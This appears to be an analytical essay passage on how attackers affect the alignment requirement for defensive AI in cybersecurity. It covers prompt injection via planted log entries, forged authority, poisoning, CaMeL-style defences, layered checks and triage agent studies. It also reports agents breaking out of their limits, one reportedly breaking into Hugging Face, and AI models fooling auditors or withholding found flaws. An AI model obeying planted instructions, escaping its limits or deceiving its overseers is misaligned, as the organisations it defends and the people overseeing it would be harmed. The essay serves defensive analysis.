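The case for cheaper measures also relies on attackers taking the easiest route. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record. Companies can make a model harder to attack without changing it, for instance by requiring people to register before querying it, or by adding rules that people have written and checked. In one case, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to fool a Chinese tax office's face recognition system and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office should have registered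 people in person and issued each of them a cryptographic key.

They make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also think robust models are most useful when attackers can take apart a copy of the model, and they call robust models one of the few workable remedies for the Cylance bypass. These exceptions cover a large part of defensive AI, including antivirus products and banks' fraud detectors. The argument is therefore more useful to an ordinary company that buys a detector than to the company that makes it.

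Raff and colleagues also seem to underestimate poisoning, which they call unrealistic for an attacker without full access. Spammers had already made several large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter, and the later result on 250 planted documents suggests that poisoning can take less effort than they assumed. They do expect, however, that fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in as companies fix their ordinary weaknesses.

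### Keeping untrusted text away from instructions

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position on prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, because a language model, unlike a database, only predicts the next piece of text.

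He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Since designers can't eliminate this weakness in a language model, he advises them to reduce the chance and impact of an attack, and to consider not using a language model if the remaining risk is too high. He prefers safeguards in ordinary software to filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also recommends logging failed attempts to use tools, since an attacker will probably need several tries to perfect an attack.

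*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such safeguards must make it impossible for untrusted text an agent has read to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. The most elaborate underlies CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

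CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. An analyst might ask it to review last night's alerts and file a report on each.

1. A privileged model reads the analyst's request, but none of the alerts, and writes a short program. The program fetches each alert, has it assessed and files the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the calls to other tools.
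3. When the program needs someone to read an alert, the software passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as "assessment 1". The privileged model can use the name in its program but never sees the answer.
5. The software tags each stored value with its origin and checks the tag before letting a tool use the value.

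If an intruder plants a log entry containing an order to disconnect a server, the attack will fail however easily the quarantined model is fooled. That model is the only one that reads the order, and it can't disconnect anything. The program also contains no step that disconnects a server.

But the intruder can still corrupt the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the email's contents, though not its recipient. This is a serious gap for a triage assistant, because people use it for its assessments. If planted text persuades the quarantined model that an intrusion is a routine backup, CaMeL will file that assessment. Restricting the model to a few set answers doesn't solve this, since "harmless" has to be one of them.

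A simpler design from the same paper gives each document to a separate model. A planted note can then affect the verdict on its own log entry but not on any other. The drawback is that a model that sees one entry at a time will miss intrusions that are only visible across several entries, such as a login from a new country followed by a bulk download.

CaMeL also can't handle tasks that nobody can plan before reading the evidence. An investigator might find an unfamiliar file name in one log, search for it on other machines and discover a stolen account, which leads to a third search. The privileged model can write a program with some of these branches in advance, but it can't respond to unexpected evidence because it isn't allowed to see it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so their designs deliberately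 prevent agents from doing some tasks.

One can prove that a design of this general kind blocks certain attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent that may obey planted text with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys it. The first agent counts as secure if planted text lets an attacker learn nothing about the user's private data that the attacker couldn't also have learned from the reference agent. For example, if an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, a planted order to send the calendar leaks nothing extra, because the attacker could have obtained it with a genuine request.

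Dongol proves that a "fence" makes any fixed plan secure in this sense. Before the model can act on the first untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool that planted text could lead the model to misuse. The result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection, but it assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single action and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It covers attackers who see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The proof covers only leaks, not attacks that make an agent do damage without revealing anything, such as by closing an alert.

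The fence also blocks legitimate work. For example, an agent that has to reply to an email after reading it can no longer send the reply. Dongol notes that a control that refuses every action would score perfectly on the security test, so designers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

### Limiting authority

Limits on a model's authority reduce the harm from a wrong verdict, whatever caused it, so they help both when an intruder provokes a reaction and when planted text misleads the model. Official guidance relies heavily on such limits. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends giving agents only the access their tasks require, and having designers or operators, not the agent, decide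 which actions need a person's approval. It also recommends putting the ability to contain and undo damage ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

The joint advice also says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out an agent that can disconnect a hospital's servers. The Australian Signals Directorate's separate advice for defenders, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), is more permissive. It envisages AI carrying out several prepared responses at once, at machine speed, while people keep control of high-impact decisions. It says that actions an AI takes by itself should be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

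Disconnecting one laptop for 30 minutes meets that standard, but suspending every account in a pharmacy chain is too broad to meet it. The suspension is also less reversible than it looks, since staff can restore the accounts on Monday but can't fill the weekend's orders on time. A designer therefore has to consider whether people can undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

Later guidance followed incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with low-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy only as confidence and safeguards improve. In August the NCSC published advice to use until its formal guidance is ready. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC tells organisations not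 to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends running higher-risk agents in isolated environments, blocking network connections by default, issuing credentials that expire quickly and keeping the ability to halt an agent at once. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in these controls, including isolation.

Limiting a system's authority sacrifices some of the speed that made automation attractive. Suppose ransomware on a laptop encrypts 1,000 files a minute. A system that disconnects the laptop after six seconds loses 100 files, while one that waits 15 minutes for an analyst's approval loses 15,000. Letting the system act is clearly better here, because disconnecting a laptop does little harm if the alarm is false. The choice is harder for a server that runs a hospital's pharmacy, where ransomware and an unnecessary disconnection could both be dangerous.

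One compromise is to limit how many machines the system can disconnect without approval, for example to five an hour. An intruder who provokes false alarms can then disrupt only five machines an hour, but if ransomware spreads to 50 machines within minutes, the system will reach its limit almost immediately and need approval to disconnect the rest.

Requests for approval can overwhelm people, just as false alarms can. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and the joint advice notes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Approving classes of small, reversible actions in advance reduces the number of requests, so analysts have time to review the rest.

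A person's approval should also cover a specific action. Dongol describes an assistant whose user, Alice, has to approve each email it sends. If her approval covers the next email regardless of content, planted text can make the assistant send her private data instead. That uses up the approval, so her real reply never goes out. If she approves the exact text, the assistant can't send the private data unless it happens to match her reply. For the same reason, an analyst should approve disconnecting a particular laptop, not disconnecting "a machine".

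### Layers that fail separately

A company can also arrange for several different defences to stand between an attacker and the damage. Suppose a hostile file has to get past three layers and each misses 10% of such files. If the misses are independent, all three layers miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of the files. This is an excellent result from three mediocre defences, and it explains much of the appeal of layering.

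Now suppose there is a 5% chance that something defeats all three layers at once, and that they otherwise fail independently as before. The combined miss rate becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the shared failure, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 5.0%. Halving the chance of a shared failure would bring it down to 2.6%.

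Testing each layer by itself won't reveal whether the layers miss the same files. Three layers could each miss 10% of hostile files in separate tests and together miss either 0.1% or 5%, depending on how many of the same files they miss. To measure the combined rate, the company has to run the same hostile files through every layer and count how many get past all of them. The result is still only an average over the test files, and an attacker who discovers a weakness the layers share can use it every time.

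Layers can fail together when they depend on the same thing. Three detectors might be trained on the same public collection of labelled files, or copy one another's verdicts, as antivirus companies did in Kaspersky's experiment. They might use different methods but read the same log, in which an intruder has forged an entry. An intruder might also be able to switch them all off with one stolen administrator password.

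Using one AI to check another is a particularly doubtful way to add a layer of defense. The joint advice suggests a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and redundant agents that check each other's outputs. This can help, because an attacker has to deceive both. But two copies of one model will tend to be fooled by the same trick, and even different models may have learned from similar text. In the Friendly Fire attack, a second AI system was supposed to judge whether commands were safe, and the agents still ran the attacker's program.

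Layers that don't use machine learning are more likely to fail independently of the model. A bank can delay the first large payment to any new recipient by a day, whatever score its fraud model gives. The rule is crude and annoys honest customers, but an attacker can't get around it by making a payment resemble the customer's normal spending. Backups that nobody can alter from the company's network limit the damage from ransomware even if it goes undetected.

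Raff and colleagues give a real example of layers limiting an attack. Researchers found that the security company Proofpoint included information from its spam filter in the emails it processed. They used this information to build a copy of the filter's model and then fooled the original. Raff and colleagues consider the overall risk low because the attack didn't affect other parts of the detection system. But their source is Proofpoint's own response, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the altered spam those other parts would have caught.

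Adding layers increases false alarms if any one layer can raise an alarm. Three layers that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless events would produce about 3,000 false alarms per million events, compared with 1,000 for a single layer. Requiring two layers to agree would remove most of these but let more attacks through. Delays and backups avoid this trade-off because they don't depend on an alarm, but they have other drawbacks.

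### Work that someone can check

A model requires much less trust when others can check its output without relying on its judgement. For example, a model might write a patch that makes a routine check whether a user's text will fit in the memory set aside for it. A tester can send text that is too long to both versions of the routine, confirm that the old one fails and the new one rejects it, and then run the program's usual tests to see whether the patch has broken anything else.

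If the model has checked the wrong length, this test will probably expose the mistake, whether the model was careless, confused or deceived by a misleading comment in the code. But the test has to come from a source other than the model, because a model that misunderstands the code may write a test with the same misunderstanding. The tester also has to run it on an isolated machine, because it executes code that an attacker may have helped write.

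Tests cover only the cases somebody tries. A patch might reject a text that is 1,000 characters too long but accept one that is one character too long. It might also introduce a new flaw that the usual tests don't cover.

A machine-checked proof can cover every case. Here the model would have to prove that no text of any length makes the routine write outside its space, in a form that a proof checker can verify step by step. The checker is ordinary software, so it will reject a faulty argument, however persuasive. People don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they do need to trust the checker and make sure the proved statement is the one they care about. For example, a proof that the routine never writes outside its space doesn't show whether it reveals passwords.

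Dongol's work shows how much can depend on that second condition. It contains about 31,600 lines checked with Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying proofs, so readers don't have to check every step themselves. But the theorems apply only to systems that meet seven assumptions. One is that trusted software runs the plan, so that the model can't skip or change a step. If a company's system breaks that assumption, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to that system.

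Many defensive jobs don't produce anything so easy to check. The Australian advice for defenders is to compare an AI's output with the evidence before acting on it, which works best when the AI reports an attack. A model that claims to have found a flaw can supply an input that triggers it, and a triage assistant can point to the log entries that record a bulk download. A verdict of "harmless", which is what most attackers want, is much harder to support because the checker would have to look through everything the model might have missed.

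## What adversarial exposure adds to the alignment requirement

The task-level alignment argument is that a limited job needs only limited alignment. The presence of attackers does not affect some of the argument's premises but badly weakens others.

The premise that alignment comes in degrees still holds when attackers target defensive AI. A filter on one person's mail needs less alignment than a system that can disconnect a hospital's servers. Attackers also don't change how much ability or authority a job requires, which is low for some defensive jobs and high for others.

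Another premise is that a system is aligned enough if it behaves acceptably on the inputs it receives in its job. This is still true but much harder to apply, because spammers and other attackers adapt their inputs to the system. A developer therefore has to consider any input an attacker could feasibly write after studying the system.

The argument also relies on a system's abilities and authority to limit the damage it can do. They do limit direct damage, since a mail filter can't empty a bank account. But a defender mostly does harm by letting an attacker through, and the loss then depends on what the attacker can do. A triage assistant that can only rank alerts can still rank an alert about a database theft last.

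Attackers most weaken the last two premises, that errors are tolerable if people and other safeguards catch most of them, and that testing before release can measure them. An attacker who finds one error can repeat it, or can overwhelm analysts with false alarms. Testing measures ordinary errors well, but it gives only a lower bound on the errors an attacker can cause, and it may miss a backdoor completely.

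### Why the bar seems to rise

Suppose a security system can disconnect any of a company's 1,000 machines for an hour. Losing one of the ten most important machines costs $100,000, and losing any other costs $100. A false alarm on a random machine costs about $1,100 on average. An attacker who can choose the machine will choose one of the ten, so the same mistake costs about 90 times as much. Limiting the system's authority still caps the damage, but an attacker can reach that cap, which random errors rarely do.

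The attacker's choice also makes the system's own aims matter less. If planted text persuades a well-meaning system to disconnect the payment server, the company loses as much as if the system had wanted to harm it.

Test results also lose value over time. Hoffman describes a 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 defences that others had presented at leading conferences, even though those defences had already been tested against repeated attacks. A company that tests a detector learns only how it handles the attacks its testers could devise at the time.

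*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay on AI safety, argues more generally that people who build a useful system among much more powerful optimisers (people or machines that search for ways to achieve their goals) must do extra work to secure it, or others will take it over. It compares partial oversight to watching prisoners in one office block, which may only lead them to dig their tunnel in another. On this view, someone who patches each flaw and then relaxes assumes that nobody powerful is looking for the next one.

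The essay is mainly about future AI far more capable than people, including AI that turns against its developers. One commenter replies that developers should try to avoid creating such an adversary, because security is so difficult. That is sensible advice for training an AI, and Pope makes a similar point. But a bank can't follow it, because thieves already exist. The essay's gloomiest conclusions don't apply to the bank either, because most thieves aren't vastly more capable than it is.

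### Loyal but gullible

One reply is that this case shows a need for robustness but doesn't change the alignment requirement. A guard who admits a burglar with a convincing forged pass may be perfectly loyal, and more loyalty wouldn't help.

FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives this reply some support. It distinguishes a main AI system, which acts in the world, from "helper" systems that people use to train or check it. According to the essay, an aligned but exploitable main system "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if the system can improve itself and fix its weaknesses. The essay's main concern is capable, misaligned AIs that exploit others, and it describes exploited systems as unlikely to cause catastrophes directly.

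Robustness doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that image classifiers built to resist tiny changes to pictures can meet this standard and still draw the boundaries between categories very differently from people. Matching human categories is a narrower sense of alignment, but the finding is another reason to measure robustness and alignment separately.

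FAR.AI's essay also includes the counterargument that if nobody ever solves adversarial robustness, good intentions won't be enough for an AI that others can trick into acting against people's interests. An aligned but exploitable AI might also fail to hold bad actors in check. That is the whole job of a defensive AI, so the essay's reassurance about main systems is weakest for defensive AI.

Some of the essay's helpers are defensive AI. For example, a helper might inspect another AI for signs that it is deceiving people, and that AI might try to pass the inspection. The essay rates the risk to such auditing tools as low to medium, because the inspected AI isn't normally rewarded for fooling them. But it also expects a company to adjust the training and try again if its expensive new AI fails a check. Each retry gives the AI another chance to pass by fooling the helper.

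Whether hijacking counts as an alignment failure depends partly on definitions. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) uses "adversarial alignment" for how aligned models behave on hostile inputs, and argues that training methods which ignore such inputs are unlikely to remove the risk of catastrophe. If alignment means pursuing what one's principals want, a triage assistant deceived by a forged log entry is still aligned, but one that obeys an intruder's order to stop looking is not, at least while it obeys. So the reply that hijacking is not an alignment failure is right about deception but only partly right about obedience. The security team still has to stop the intruder in both cases.

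### Other AI has enemies too

Other AI faces adversaries too. People jailbreak customer-service chatbots, and web assistants read pages that anyone can write. According to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, people tried so hard to manipulate Google's search rankings that the company's network experts had to become security experts. Attackers' AI can face adversaries as well. Defenders have long used honeypots, decoy systems or data that lure intruders into revealing their methods, and Hoffman describes research on using machine learning to tailor them to an attack in progress. If nearly all AI faces adversaries, defensive AI might need no more alignment than the rest.

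Hoffman thinks cyber defence is "uniquely onerous" for machine learning, because attackers can probe it constantly and learn from one another's results. He contrasts it with autonomous weapons, which also face enemies but fight only occasionally and whose capabilities change more slowly. Failure also hurts defenders more than attackers. The NorForge campaign succeeded even though its AI agents failed at most of the sites they tried, whereas a defender that failed as often would be nearly useless.

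Still, the reply is right that "defensive" is the wrong category. A coding assistant that reads strangers' code may be as exposed as a triage assistant, and far more exposed than a tool that looks for flaws in private code. It makes more sense to base the requirement on exposure and possible harm. Many defensive jobs and some ordinary ones will then have to meet a high standard.

### Compared with what?

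A company that rejects an imperfect AI is left with tired analysts and older software, which are also imperfect. Hoffman says the status quo in cybersecurity isn't working, and gives the example of malware that rewrites itself to evade antivirus programs that look for known patterns. People can also be manipulated. FAR.AI's essay mentions cult members who have given up their possessions, liberty and sometimes their lives.

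An example supports this reply. If analysts can read only 48 of a day's 480 alerts and choose them at random, they have a 10% chance of reading the one that matters. In Pandey and Bhujang's worst result for classifying logs, forged authority made an unprotected model miss 68% of malicious entries. An assistant that did as badly would still flag the important alert 32% of the time. If it raised few enough false alarms for the analysts to read everything it flagged, the company would be better off using it than choosing alerts at random.

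But the calculation assumes that the analysts would otherwise have chosen at random. A company with good rules might do worse by replacing them, and most comparisons with older tools are too weak to show whether it would. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a language model caught every attack in a small triage test, while a set of fixed rules caught 75%. The test had only six artificial alerts, so the difference was one missed attack.

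*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which language-model agents received 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on a company network and could search the surrounding logs. Five common agent designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, although nobody had planted text to mislead them. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1%.

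An older kind of tool would have done well on this sample. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that react to web requests the server has rejected, and no harmless alert came from either rule. A one-line instruction to escalate those alerts would have raised no false alarms and missed five attacks, compared with AIDA's seven. This is partly hindsight, because on most networks harmless visitors and broken links would set off the same rules. But it shows how much the answer depends on which older tool the AI replaces.

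The comparison also has to include attackers, who adapt to whatever the company installs. A language model might follow an instruction planted in a log, which a fixed rule that counts rejected requests can't do. Pandey and Bhujang didn't give their forged notes to human analysts, so nobody knows whether analysts would have done better. But analysts at least differ from one another, whereas the same note could mislead a model used by a thousand companies at every one of them.

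### Work that attackers barely touch

The last reply is that some defensive AI has little contact with attackers. Hoffman says automated vulnerability testing may be among the areas most ready for machine learning at scale, because the security of the AI itself matters less there. A tool that searches a company's private code for flaws can do a lot of good without reading anything an attacker wrote.

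This is correct, so not all defensive AI needs unusual robustness. But low exposure depends on how a company sets up the job, and it can disappear when the setup changes. In the Friendly Fire demonstration, the job was also security testing, but the code came from outside and the agents could run it. Hoffman was writing in 2021, before companies commonly gave this work to language models that can treat a sentence in the documentation as an instruction.

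### Better values, more robustness or stronger evidence

People who say that defensive AI needs "more alignment" could mean that it needs better values, that it needs more robustness, or that its owners need stronger evidence before they trust it. The arguments above support these claims to very different degrees.

The case for more robustness is the most direct. Attackers look for the worst case and can use a defender for their own ends, so it matters how the defender behaves on inputs the attackers choose. But the company doesn't have to get all of this robustness from the model. For example, if a bank's one-day delay on large payments stops a theft that its fraud model missed, the bank's defences as a whole were robust enough.

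Adversarial exposure also creates a separate need for stronger evidence, because a system might be robust without anyone having good reason to believe it. Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary attacks. About 3,000 representative test cases without a miss would be enough. But no number of these cases would show that a skilled attacker can't get through, because none comes from someone who has studied the detector. To test that, the company needs people with at least a real attacker's access to try hard to break the detector, and to try again when the detector or the attackers' methods change.

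Adversarial exposure gives much less reason to demand better values. A system that finds unknown software flaws needs good values mainly because of what it can do. If it withheld the most dangerous flaws it found, that would be alarming even if no outsider had ever sent it an input. Attackers can fool a spam filter, but that is no reason to worry about the filter's values.

Bad training can leave a defensive AI with a tendency that attackers can use. For example, a triage assistant rewarded for closing alerts may have learned to accept any plausible reason to close one, and an intruder can supply that reason. The flaw would exist without the intruder, but the intruder makes it more harmful and chooses when to exploit it.

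### When alignment and robustness affect each other

The two properties overlap most in obedience. Carlsmith argues that the goal should be AI that follows people's instructions safely, meaning without going rogue. He thinks this leaves more room for error than giving an AI perfect values. A triage assistant that closes an alert because an intruder told it to hasn't gone rogue in this sense, but it has followed instructions from the wrong person. A defensive AI therefore also has to know whose instructions count, a problem Carlsmith's standard isn't meant to address.

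Forged authority fooled Pandey and Bhujang's classifier far less often when the prompt labelled the log fields as untrusted data, but the rate rose again when they also restricted the model to a fixed set of answers. So the model could make some use of the distinction between its principals and everyone else, though not consistently.

A model can also reject too many instructions. If it learned to ignore every instruction that arrived while it was working, it would resist many hijackings but might also ignore an analyst who told it to stop. Alignment researchers want AI to accept correction from its principals, and a defender that accepted none would also be dangerous. Giving analysts a separate channel that outsiders can't write to is better than relying on the model to infer who sent an instruction.

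Alignment training can even help an attacker. A model that has learned not to assist with weapons may stop reading a file that mentions them, and GuardBreaker was apparently meant to trigger this response. The value behind the refusal is good, but the model mistakenly treats reading a dangerous request as equivalent to fulfilling it. Training a model to refuse more often could make that mistake more common.

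A filter against prompt injection can create the same opening. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put such a filter in front of a model that analyses security logs. The filter caught 189 of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 50 for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But when it blocks an input, it returns a standard refusal and the main model never sees the log. An intruder could therefore plant a crude instruction so that the filter catches it and nobody analyses the rest of the entry.

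The company can prevent this by sending every blocked log to an analyst, which should take little time if false alarms are as rare as they were in the test. But the 189 successes don't show that the filter would stop a skilled intruder. All 200 hostile inputs came from public collections of harmful requests, some further disguised, and only ten posed as system messages. The forged administrator's notes that worked so well for Pandey and Bhujang are a different kind of attack.

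### Three defensive jobs

How much alignment a defensive AI needs depends on who writes its input, what it is allowed to do and whether anyone can check its work. These factors differ sharply between three common jobs.

| | Offline patching | Alert triage | Automatic isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input | Mostly the company's own developers | Security software, which copies in the intruder's text | The intruder, by acting on a machine |
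| What the system may do | Propose a patch | Decide which alerts people read | Disconnect machines |
| Whether others can check the output | Usually, with tests or a proof | Reports of attacks, yes; "harmless", rarely | Mostly after the machine is offline |

In *offline patching*, a model reads a company's code on an isolated machine and proposes repairs. The task-level argument works well here because few attackers can write to the code, a patch does nothing until someone accepts it, and a tester can confirm that it fixes the vulnerability. Adversarial exposure therefore adds little to the alignment requirement, though it would add more if the code included work from outside contributors.

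The company also relies on the model to report every flaw it finds, and tests of a patch can't show whether it did. A company that uses a very capable model for this job therefore has reason to care about the model's values. It could also run a second tool or hire human testers to look for flaws the model withheld.

*Alert triage* can give an assistant more authority than sorting a list suggests. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review, in which case closing it is a final decision, and the one an intruder wants. The agents in their study didn't take special care with this decision. They ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and four of the five approaches found fewer records before closing.

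The agents also too readily treated a lack of evidence as a sign that an alert was harmless. When their searches for surrounding activity found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. This was a failure of reliability, since nobody was trying to cause it. It might become a failure of robustness if an intruder could delete the relevant records or avoid leaving them.

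Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. AIDA instead has one agent propose a decision, a second challenge it from a separate context, and a third act as judge. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals without making any right ones wrong.

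AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. If analysts spent ten minutes on each alert they received, the 1,247 alerts in the test would take them about 38 hours with AIDA and 18 to 29 hours with the others. The extra time is probably worthwhile for the company if AIDA really does reduce misses from 40% to 3%. But all of AIDA's agents rely on the same logs, so a forged entry could mislead the agent that proposes a decision, the one that challenges it and the judge. Tsegai and colleagues' main test doesn't show whether this would happen, because nobody had planted text to mislead the agents.

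Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields that support any verdict of "harmless", and that it not recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence. For severe alerts, they would treat its output only as advice. These rules make the model less useful, but they make triage more like patching, where little depends on trusting the model. The logs remain just as untrustworthy, so a triage model still needs to be robust and regularly tested by people trying to deceive it.

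An attacker can exploit *automatic isolation* by getting the system to leave an infected machine connected or to disconnect a healthy one. Koutidis and colleagues include the second attack in their threat model, and note that in a factory a wrong response could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller, which makes it a safety problem.

In this design, the language model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or disabling an account, and supplies the target. Ordinary software checks the target's format and builds the command, so the model never writes one itself. An attacker can therefore influence only the action and the target. This is a big improvement on a model that can type anything, but an attacker could still get the model to block the payment server, because the server's address would pass the format check.

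Adding the filter also raised the typical response time on the researchers' test computer from 0.3 seconds to 14. At 1,000 files a minute, ransomware would encrypt about 235 files in that time. When a small model screened inputs first, the typical time fell to 0.2 seconds, but the combination caught only 58% of the hostile inputs. Koutidis and colleagues advise using the system with human approval or after a delay, which gives up much of the speed that makes automatic isolation attractive.

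A company could instead let a simple detector disconnect a laptop when files on it are being encrypted, and use the language model only to investigate afterwards. The detector doesn't process language, so an intruder can't give it instructions. Someone could still trigger it by encrypting harmless files, and better values wouldn't prevent that. The company would have to limit which machines the detector can disconnect, and for how long.
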